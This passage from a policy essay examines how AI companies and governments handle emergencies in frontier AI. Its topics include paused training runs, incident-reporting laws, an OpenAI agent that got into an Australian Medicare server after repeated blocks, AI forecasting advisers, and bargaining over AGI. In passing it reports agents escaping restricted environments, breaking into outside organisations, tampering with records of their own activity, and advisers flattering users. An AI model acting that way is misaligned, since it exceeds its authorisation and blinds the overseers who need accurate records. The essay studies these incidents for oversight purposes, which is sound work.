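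This pause and the condition for ending it were also improvised. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which no outsider could check. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and restarted. The public learned of the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research reported several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

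**GPT-6.1 Astra.** On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version of Astra, which was due for release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision fits the framework, which bars the release of a model this capable unless its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders decide and a board committee provides oversight. In its August and September posts, OpenAI did not say what part any of them had played.

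Anthropic also paused some work that summer, five months after dropping its general pledge. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its remaining promises to delay did not require these pauses, because they depend on what competitors are doing.

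Anthropic's and OpenAI's written promises were a poor guide to what they would do. Anthropic stopped some work although no rule required it to, while OpenAI continued some work that it arguably should have stopped under its own rule. Both paused after embarrassing incidents, and nobody knows whether they would have paused for a danger that had not yet harmed anyone.

### What the law adds

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it is voluntary. Three laws have more force:

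| | What a company must do at a decision point | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord (September 2026) | Use internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Follow its own published safety framework; publish a report when it releases a new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
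| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act (enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026) | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; obey orders to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

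SB 53 deals with part of the time-inconsistency problem by making it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework. But the developer writes that framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic responds to such laws partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so California may not be able to enforce a pledge in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

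For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's fine of 3% of turnover equals $600 million, or 11 days' revenue. Only the EU's fine is large enough by itself to change a decision about a major model. The power to take a model off the market may matter even more.

However, that power applies to models on the European market, and OpenAI used some of the models behind the July break-in and the September pause only internally. SB 53 requires summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, but normally only every three months, and the Hugging Face attack lasted three days.

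California might not have counted that attack as a critical incident. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents had tried to tamper with the records of their own activity, according to Chan and colleagues, so a regulator could have argued that the attack counted or that it didn't.

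None of the three laws sets a test that a company must pass before it restarts training it has paused for safety reasons. Even without knowing in advance what the right test is, legislators could require an independent evaluator to confirm the repairs before training restarts, and require the company to announce the restart on the day it happens.

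## How should companies and governments organise for fast, accountable decisions?

A rule for stopping a training run is useless if nobody with the authority to stop it hears about the problem. In a crisis, somebody has to notice the problem and tell the right people. A named person, or a deputy, then has to choose between options that others have already prepared, and someone independent should challenge the choice. Somebody also has to keep a record so that outsiders can judge the decision later. Australia's experience in 2026 shows how badly the early steps can go.

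### How the news reached Canberra

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, failed to get private data from a national health institute. It then turned to a Medicare statistics website belonging to the agency Services Australia, where it got the server to run its commands without a password. It read internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

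In November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from them, in Australian time:

| Date | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare website | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
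| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have been told | 92 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one more day before the email because it starts from 18 June, the US date when the agent got in.

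Detection took the longest. OpenAI found the intrusion only when it reviewed billions of evaluation and training runs. The agent was blocked repeatedly before it got through, so an alarm for repeated blocks might have gone off the same day. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that staff could now stop training if new monitoring showed a model using the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

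Notification was the clearest failure, because OpenAI knew about the intrusion but took 29 days to send an email. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributes the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". But Services Australia owned the server and was better placed to check. Once its staff saw the email, they confirmed the flaw in four days, including a weekend.

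OpenAI has a "Slow Track" for publishing incidents that affect other organisations. Some delay in telling the public makes sense, because publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it would help attackers. But that risk doesn't justify a delay in telling the owner of the affected server.

The government handled its side badly too. OpenAI's email sat for more than 35 hours in a public mailbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day and which attracted hoaxes. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Tony Burke, the minister for cyber security, has said AI cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about 10 hours.

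A deadline like New York's, 72 hours from when the company discovered the incident, would have brought the notice forward to 15 August, but it would not have affected the 54 days before that. A company also needs a better contact for the warning, such as a duty officer who answers the telephone at night. Both sides could test the number every month, and the company could send a two-line warning first and the details later.

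The delay did little damage this time because the agent had seen only aggregate statistics and internal files. If it had still been active, the government would have spent three months unaware of an intruder.

### A decision-maker and a deputy

Naming a decision-maker keeps people from waiting for one another once a warning arrives. When a tsunami knocked out cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the president of its owner, TEPCO, was travelling in western Japan and the chairman was in China. The next day, the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, was pumping seawater into a reactor to cool it. A TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office told him to stop because the prime minister hadn't approved it yet, but Yoshida only pretended to obey and kept pumping.

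That was probably the right decision, but no organisation should depend on its staff disobeying orders. Yoshida needed to know beforehand what he could do without asking. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises organisations to make a named executive accountable for the risks from attackers' AI and from the organisation's own AI. It also advises boards to accept in advance that online services may go down briefly during urgent repairs, so that technicians don't have to seek permission while an attack is under way.

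Having a deputy makes it more likely that someone can be reached quickly. If an official can get to a phone within an hour 90% of the time, adding an equally reliable deputy raises the chance of reaching at least one of them to 99%, provided the same event doesn't cut off both.

### Options prepared beforehand

Decision-makers who have nothing prepared tend to have to choose between doing nothing and doing something drastic. American stock exchanges avoid this with circuit breakers. If the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, trading stops for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. The exchanges used the 15-minute halt four times in March 2020, without anyone having to argue about whether to stop trading or for how long.

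Chan and colleagues want governments to develop a comparable tool for pausing particular AI research workloads. A workload is one job running on a data centre's chips, such as a training run. Pausing only that job matters because the same data centre may be running services for hospitals and banks. An official would need to know where the job was running and who could stop it. The operator would have to save the job's state so that the company could resume it, and somebody would have to check that the company hadn't moved it elsewhere. Governments would have to work this out with companies and data centre operators before an emergency.

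Chan and colleagues also propose emergency response plans for several kinds of crisis, including mass job losses, geopolitical instability and loss of control over AI. These plans would need different people in charge, because a labour ministry can pay unemployment benefits but can't isolate a data centre.

The United States has begun with coordination. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

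Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes the Super Intelligence Force as a coordinator of the federal response, not a regulator. That role doesn't let the force itself order a company to stop a training run, though its members could use their own agencies' powers. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do. If the count started with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the force will examine how companies report AI incidents and how the government could respond better under existing law.

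The force could fix notification problems like Australia's. It is less well suited to challenging a decision to press ahead, because its job is also to keep America in the lead. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

### Outsiders who can look inside

Independent review guards against a group becoming overconfident. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, a few analysts who hadn't worked on the case took only a few days to review the evidence that he was in the compound. One put the chance at about 40%, while the CIA's lead analyst had said 95%. President Obama still ordered the raid, but he knew how much the estimate depended on whom he asked.

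An AI company could get this kind of challenge from outsiders who work inside it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Both pledges are voluntary. A month later, the Australian parliamentary inquiry recommended placing independent experts in leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents.

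How much such people could achieve depends on what they are allowed to see, whom they are allowed to tell, and whether they can stop anything. METR's 2026 reviews fell short on all three. METR had not verified OpenAI's repairs when it reported, Anthropic redacted much of what METR published about it, and METR had no authority to halt training at either company.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who have worked at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, have much stronger rights. They can enter without notice, and plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. They report to the commission, which publishes their findings and can order a plant to shut down.

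Even that arrangement can fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of an American football into the reactor's steel lid. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the pressure. The hole had grown over several years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of 2001, but the commission let it run until February 2002. Its inspector general concluded that the commission did this largely to spare the owner the cost, but the commission's chairman disputed that conclusion.

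An inspector on site may miss a problem, and a regulator may not use its power to stop work. AI evaluators would need a specific list of things to check, such as which systems can start training runs without approval. They would also need the right to call a regulator without asking the company. A regulator that decided not to act on a warning should have to explain why in writing.

It is harder to say whether evaluators should be able to stop work themselves. They could act within minutes, but one mistaken or dishonest evaluator could hold up a company for weeks. One compromise is to let an evaluator impose a 48-hour hold, which the regulator would have to confirm or lift. The company could lose two days to a false alarm, but a manager under pressure to launch couldn't ignore the warning.

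### A record that others can check

Records make it harder for people to rewrite their reasons afterwards. Messages released by the Australian government show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. Senator Fatima Payman had to ask for the documents, and parliament received them more than two months after OpenAI's email. In AI research, records also have to be kept where the agents can't reach them, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

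The government's review is less useful to outsiders. The prime minister's department ran it with several agencies, including Services Australia, whose mailbox was part of the problem. The government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all but did not release the report or its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Readers therefore can't tell whether the recommendations address what the reviewers found.

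Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator that could impose large fines. The law, which his government plans to introduce in 2027, would require companies to report incidents quickly, allow independent testing and publish safety plans. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

Two of the recommendations could work against each other. One is to give legal protection to companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. The other is for officials to consider new criminal penalties, including an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. The AI researcher Toby Walsh favours criminal liability because, he argues, AI companies are too rich for fines to hurt. But an executive who might go to prison will want a lawyer to read an incident report before the company sends it, which delays the warning. The law could reduce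 that delay by protecting what a company reports within the deadline and punishing concealment heavily.

### When preparation makes abuse easier

Emergency preparations can also help someone seize power. Chan and colleagues warn that a government that can pause any company's research could pause research at every company except a favoured one. A small group that receives warnings first can exaggerate them. If the group also controls the most capable AI, it may know far more than the legislators and judges who are supposed to restrain it, and it could use the AI to persuade or intimidate them.

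AI could also replace people who might refuse orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag legislators out, but Yoon denied it. The soldiers didn't drag them out, and about two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 legislators voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it partly credited the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines that obeyed every order might have cleared the building before the legislators could vote.

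Refusing to prepare doesn't solve this problem, because a frightened government will improvise emergency powers anyway, probably with fewer limits. But the objection is a strong reason to keep each power narrow and build its safeguards at the same time.

| Safeguard | Abuse it guards against | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | A temporary power becomes permanent | None at first; later, officials must stop to justify a renewal |
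| Legislative review | A leader alone decides whether the emergency is real | None if the vote comes afterwards; hours or days if it comes first |
| Shared access and approval | One group controls the information or the AI | Minutes to hours for a second approval; more people could leak secrets |
| Published rules | Officials invent reasons to favour one company | Months of drafting beforehand; little on the day |
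| AI systems that refuse unlawful orders | A leader replaces people who would have refused | Delay whenever a system wrongly refuses a lawful order |

A time limit works only if the power ends by default. President Carter declared a national emergency over the American hostages in Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later. Congress can vote to end such an emergency, but the president can veto the vote, as Trump did in 2019 to keep his emergency at the Mexican border in force. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, by contrast, ministers can make emergency regulations at once, but the regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case.

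A government could follow the British pattern for pausing an AI workload. An official could order a pause of, say, 72 hours, and a judge or legislative committee would have to approve anything longer. Engineers might not understand the fault before the pause ends, so the judge or committee would have to be ready to meet within the 72 hours.

Requiring approval from two offices need not be slow if both have deputies. If two officials must agree and each can be reached 90% of the time, both can be reached only 81% of the time. If each has a deputy who can be reached as often, both offices can respond about 98% of the time. The two offices should answer to different people, because a president who can dismiss both officials effectively needs only one approval.

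Published rules should state which evidence justifies a pause and require officials to treat every company the same way. Companies could use the details to stay just below the threshold for a pause, so the government might keep some of its detection methods secret while publishing the standard of proof. Chan and colleagues also suggest publishing the behavioural rules for government AI systems and requiring those systems to follow the law. But someone has to decide what the law requires while it is still in dispute. Systems that refuse too readily could block a legitimate government in a real emergency, but they provide no safeguard if they accept their leader's reading of the law.

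These limits also depend on legislators and courts still being able to understand what the executive is doing. Chan and colleagues therefore want legislators, courts and ordinary citizens to have their own capable AI tools before an emergency. Such safeguards can take years to establish, while a president can create a task force in a day. Governments should start with incident reports, duty officers and records that several institutions can read, because these give nobody a new power to command. They should create a power to stop a company's research only when the law also specifies who can end the pause.

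## Can AI systems give decision-makers better advice in time?

AI systems could help legislators, ministers and company boards understand events fast enough to act on them. In 2026 the best AI forecasters roughly matched the best human ones on questions that resolved within a few months. It is much less clear that people make better decisions with AI help.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues for building helpful applications early instead of waiting for the market to produce them. Some would help people foresee problems, some would help them negotiate or monitor a treaty, and some would tackle a single danger, such as by screening orders for dangerous viruses.

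The main aim is to have each tool before the danger it addresses. Suppose AI that can design a new pathogen is 24 months away and a screening tool that could catch the design is 26 months away. Finishing the tool three months sooner would make it available one month before the AI.

Developers could do this by collecting training data, such as records of past decision-making mistakes, and by writing tests for AI systems to train against. They could also build *scaffolding*, software that guides a general model through a task step by step, or persuade whoever controls computing power to reserve some for these tools. One group can do much of this work alone, whereas delaying a dangerous capability usually takes agreement between groups. Forethought thinks that about 30% of the people working on existential risks should already be focusing on this work.

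Forecasting gives an idea of how much time such work can gain. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress. But investors would probably have paid for these systems anyway. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are the quickest to buy them. Outside funding would probably make more difference to treaty monitoring, which has few customers.

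### Forecasts and scenarios on request

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes how a forecasting tool might work. A user asks, "How good will UK AI be in two years?" The system turns this into several precise questions, such as whether a British company will have one of the world's ten best models. It estimates each answer from similar past events and current information, then explains how the precise questions may differ from what the user meant.

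AI systems can already provide a basic form of fast advice. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. All three could be wrong, but a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. At $8 each, an official could get forecasts for 20 draft policies for $160.

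A scenario tool would start from a situation and a proposed action. AI systems would play the main actors, and another, as game master, would decide what happened next. After hundreds of runs, the tool would report common outcomes and turning points, and the user could change one decision and repeat the runs. Forethought acknowledges that any bias in the game master would affect every run. The share of runs that end well is therefore no better an estimate of the real probability of success than the share of human war games that end well.

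Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) also describes personal assistants, which it calls "angels-on-the-shoulder". They could prepare briefings, ask probing questions as a coach would, or warn people who are about to do something they might regret. For example, if a director is about to vote late at night to restart a training run, an assistant might remind her that the results of the outside test she had insisted on haven't come back.

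The most ambitious idea is to automate *macrostrategy*, research on which large choices matter most for the long-term future. Forethought's 2025 proposal includes some of the tools this would need. One is a database that checks each new fact against existing conclusions and highlights where a strategy may need rethinking. Another is a system that searches through possible agreements and estimates how different coalitions would react. Researchers could prepare by saving their working notes and conversations as training material.

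A commenter on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* points out that AI improves fastest where data and feedback are plentiful, as in coding, and lags in philosophy and long-term strategy. Nobody can score a strategy paper the way a computer can check code. Researchers could plant errors in a draft and see whether the system finds them, but that would test only its ability to criticise a strategy, not its ability to develop a good one.

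### How good the forecasts are

The most careful comparison of AI and human forecasters comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. From January to April 2026, it set a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the best AI systems on 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the AI team scored −1.25, up from −20.03 in the previous contest a year earlier. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result doesn't show which team was more accurate. Nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every AI system.

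On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Hindustan Times cautions that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best and that the cup covers only about four months. Luck also plays a large part in a single tournament.

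In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, by Lightning Rod, which sells its own forecasting model, notes that the human panel last answered in 2024, on different questions. Still, most earlier claims of parity relied on weaker evidence, from tests that asked AI systems to "predict" events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that the systems may have seen the answers in their training data or in search results.

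Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because they think people are already close to the limit of what anyone can know about them. Their prediction would still hold if AI matched trained people, but a clear and lasting AI lead would refute it.

There is also some evidence that AI helps people forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24% to 28%.

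These results all concern accuracy, and none shows that people make better decisions with AI advice. An AI adviser might give two ministries the same ten suggestions, only a few of which suit either one. A ministry whose staff can pick those out could benefit, while one that acts on the others could end up worse off than without the adviser. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to give the adviser to some offices at random and compare how their decisions turned out with those of offices that didn't get it.

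### From a forecast to a choice

Decision-makers need answers to several kinds of question, and a good forecasting record covers only some of them. Suppose a frontier developer is considering a six-month slowdown:

| Question | Can anyone check the answer? | What AI can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Will a rival release a stronger model by 1 March? | Yes, on 1 March | A forecast, backed by a track record |
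| If the company slows down, will the rival overtake it? | Only if the company slows down | A forecast with a weaker record behind it |
| Would a slowdown cause the rival to slow down too? | Not directly, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise | Similar past cases and competing explanations |
| How long a delay to new medicines is a lower risk of disaster worth? | No | The arguments on each side |

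The second question is a *conditional forecast*. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. The institute is now working on a new test.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company's safeguards are weak. The company will slow down 80% of the time if they are weak, because staff usually notice, and 10% of the time if they are strong. With weak safeguards, the chance of a serious accident is 50% at full speed and 30% after slowing down. With strong ones, it is 1% either way. The correct forecasts are then:

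accident if the company slows down: (0.16 × 0.30 + 0.08 × 0.01) / 0.24 ≈ 20%

accident if it continues: (0.04 × 0.50 + 0.72 × 0.01) / 0.76 ≈ 4%

A company that always slowed down would have an accident about 7% of the time, compared with about 11% for one that never did. The forecast of an accident after a slowdown is high only because a slowdown is a sign that something is wrong. A director who took the forecasts as advice would vote to continue, even though slowing down is safer.

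The remedy is to ask for separate forecasts for weak and strong safeguards. Ten such yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, though no studies show how well it works. The method would also fail if nobody thought to include the factor that mattered. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

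AI forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, which Astral Codex Ten lists among their failures. Like human forecasters, they may rely too much on past rates of change. Metaculus instructs its own AI forecasters to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". Telling a system to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem, because the system just raises all its estimates about AI without working out the consequences.

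### Convincing advice can still be bad

MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI systems will earn trust on questions people can check, and that this trust will carry over to more controversial ones. Building that trust may take too long in a fast transition. The spring tournament ran for more than three months without showing which of the two teams was better, and a developer might replace a model before it had built up a track record. Testing systems on past events is quicker, but it works only if the systems have no access to the answers.

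People may also reject a forecast because they don't like it. Astral Codex Ten's writer belongs to a movement that has put money and effort into a verified treaty between the United States and China to slow AI. Two AI forecasters gave such a treaty chances of 1% and 2.2%. He kept his view because the question was unlike those the systems had been tested on, and admitted that this looked bad in an article about other people's stubbornness. He may be right, but anyone could use the same excuse to ignore an unwelcome forecast. Before asking for a forecast, a board could write down whether the system's record covers the question and what answer would change the plan.

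Another objection is that people learn from scenario planning mainly by taking part, so a report that arrives in five minutes can't replace it. But AI could improve the exercise by letting staff run several hundred simulations, pick the five in which the current plan does worst, and have officials play those.

Advisers may also flatter their users. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that trustworthy advisers would warn everyone about an uncontrolled intelligence explosion if it were dangerous. An adviser that told people what they wanted to hear would be useless for this. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, also by Goldhaber, compares a good adviser to a doctor, who serves a patient's health and not just their wishes. It warns that developers have an incentive to train away any concerns their models have about AI development.

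Outsiders can test for both problems. They could give an adviser the same facts twice, once from a user who wants to slow down and once from a user who wants to speed up, and see whether its probability estimates change. They could also ask models from several companies about the risks of each company's products. Agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the models may share training data and the companies may share commercial interests.

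Finding advice persuasive is weak evidence that it is good. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change strangers' views on British policy in text chats. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to research the issues for about eight hours. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

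AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

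The participants were members of the public in a paid study, not ministers with expert staff. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. But a board that votes the same evening would decide before the effect faded. The board could limit the AI adviser to two pages to reduce the advantage of volume. The remaining claims could still be false, so the board could also have someone who hasn't talked to the adviser check the main ones.

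### Deciding how an adviser should behave

A developer that writes principles for an AI adviser is deciding how thousands of copies will act in a crisis, before anyone knows who will be giving the orders.

It may not be obvious at the time that a president's order conflicts with the constitution. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of American steel mills to prevent a strike. His lawyers argued that he had the power to do it. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he didn't, but not until 55 days after the order. An AI adviser asked to plan the seizure would have had to act while the law was in dispute.

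The table compares four rules that a developer could write for such an adviser:

| Rule | Seize the steel mills | Stop legislators from voting | Defy a final court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey the president | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Refuse anything that seems unconstitutional | Depends on its own reading of the law | Refuses | Refuses |
| Obey until the Supreme Court rules | Helps for 55 days | Helps, perhaps until it is too late | Refuses |
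| Help with disputed orders, but never to stop courts or legislators from deciding | Helps for 55 days, with a warning | Refuses | Refuses |

The fourth rule looks best because it leaves disputed law to the courts and protects their ability to decide. But a disputed order could do irreversible harm in 55 days, so the rule might also require human approval from outside the president's office for any step that can't be undone. It should also say what happens after a refusal, because secretly working against an elected president would be a much more dangerous power than the limited one of declining and keeping a record.

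A company has no democratic authority to set all the rules for a government's AI adviser. A legislature could set the main ones and require notice of any change, so that a president couldn't have a rule rewritten as soon as it got in the way. Testers could give the adviser simulated orders, then swap the political parties in them to check that it treats both alike.

Government purchasing rules also affect how AI advisers behave. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* praises the Trump administration for changing federal procurement to block "ideologically biased" AI. Such a rule could make advisers more neutral, but an official might also treat an AI's refusal to carry out an unlawful order as bias.

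### Getting the tools into government

Officials can't benefit from advice that their agency won't let them use. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) attributes slow adoption in the US government to old computer systems, strict security needs, complicated purchasing, scattered data and a shortage of technical staff. Officials also get little reward for trying something new and may take the blame if it fails. The Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, which left civilian agencies far behind.

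Delay in approving AI systems is harmful when models improve quickly. Leading models gain about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. At that rate, if approval takes a year, officials will be using a system about 11 points behind the best available. For comparison, the gap between the best ordinary model and professional forecasters was about 16 points in May 2026.

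Vaintrob proposed simplifying purchasing, improving data systems, paying technical staff more and letting agencies reuse each other's approvals. She also warned that a government that adopts AI too slowly may rush to catch up in a crisis, with little time to test it or protect it from manipulation. She suggested preparing for that with emergency teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow. These teams would help only if they already had security clearances and knew the agencies' systems.

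Adoption has since accelerated, but a few large agencies still account for most of it, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Hague, Roisman and colleagues' *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* describes agencies' strategies and safeguards as not yet comprehensive enough. Britain, whose government has used the forecasting company Mantic, has gone a step further towards using AI for judgement as well as paperwork.

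Decision-makers will need practice in using AI advice as well as access to it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that using forecasts may be harder than producing them. A ministry could practise with forecasts for routine decisions, such as whether a computer project will finish on time. Staff would record their own estimate first, then the AI forecast, what they decided and what happened. After a year or so, the ministry would know which kinds of decision the system had improved, and its staff would have some practice in disagreeing with it.

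## What can rivals agree on before the decisive moment?

Good advice can show two rivals that a deal would benefit both, but some deals are possible only while neither knows who will win. People can insure their houses against lightning only because nobody knows which house it will strike. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If one country could use AGI to take control of nearly all future resources, its rivals could bargain for a share only while the winner was still uncertain.

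### Bargaining while the race is open

Suppose two powers expect one of them to win everything, and they agree that the weaker has a 20% chance and the stronger 80%. Each values a share *x* of future resources at √*x*, so extra resources matter less to a side that already has a lot. Going from nothing to a quarter of the total is worth as much as going from a quarter to all of it.

Without a deal, the weaker side's expected value is 0.2 × √1 = 0.2. A guaranteed share of 4% would be worth the same, because √0.04 = 0.2. The stronger side's expected value is 0.8, which equals a guaranteed 64%. Together they need only 68%, so 32% is left to bargain over. Splitting that evenly would give the weaker side 20% and the stronger side 80%. Those shares match their chances of winning, but neither side would risk ending up with nothing.

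If one side's chance of winning is *p*, the amount left to bargain over is:

1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

That is 50% of the total at even odds, 9.5% when one side has a 95% chance of winning, and about 2% when it has a 99% chance. Once a side has won, it has no selfish reason to share what it already holds.

Waiting reduces the expected gain even if the news might favour the weaker side. Suppose that in a year the stronger side's chance is equally likely to be 60% or 100%. The two sides would have 48% to bargain over in the first case and nothing in the second, an average of 24%, compared with 32% today.

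Forethought assumes that both sides dislike risk even more. In its example, the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets one, and each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units, which leaves 9,800 to divide. Even if one side had a 90% chance of winning, about 60% of the total would be left to divide.

These gains disappear if the assumptions change. A leader who valued every extra unit equally would want 80% of the resources in return for giving up an 80% chance of winning, and a similar rival would want the other 20%, so a deal would leave neither better off. Overconfidence could also prevent a deal. If each side thought it had an 80% chance of winning, each would demand at least 64% of the resources, or 128% between them. Rivals who hide their progress from each other could easily make that mistake.

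Forethought thinks the rest of the world should also welcome a deal, because two powers with different values leave more room for diversity than one. That is probably true, but if the United States and China split everything between them, other countries would depend on their goodwill. A deal that included those countries from the start would be fairer.

### What would hold the winner to the deal?

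Enforcement is the weak point. No court can make a great power hand over resources, and sanctions wouldn't deter a country that was about to become stronger than all the others combined.

The deal doesn't need perfect enforcement, though. In the example, the stronger side values its guaranteed 80% at √0.8, or about 0.89. If trying to take everything and failing would leave it with nothing, it gains by trying only if its chance of success is above about 89%. The weaker side, with 20%, gains by trying only if its chance is above about 45%. So the two sides have to keep each other's chances below those levels for as long as the deal lasts.

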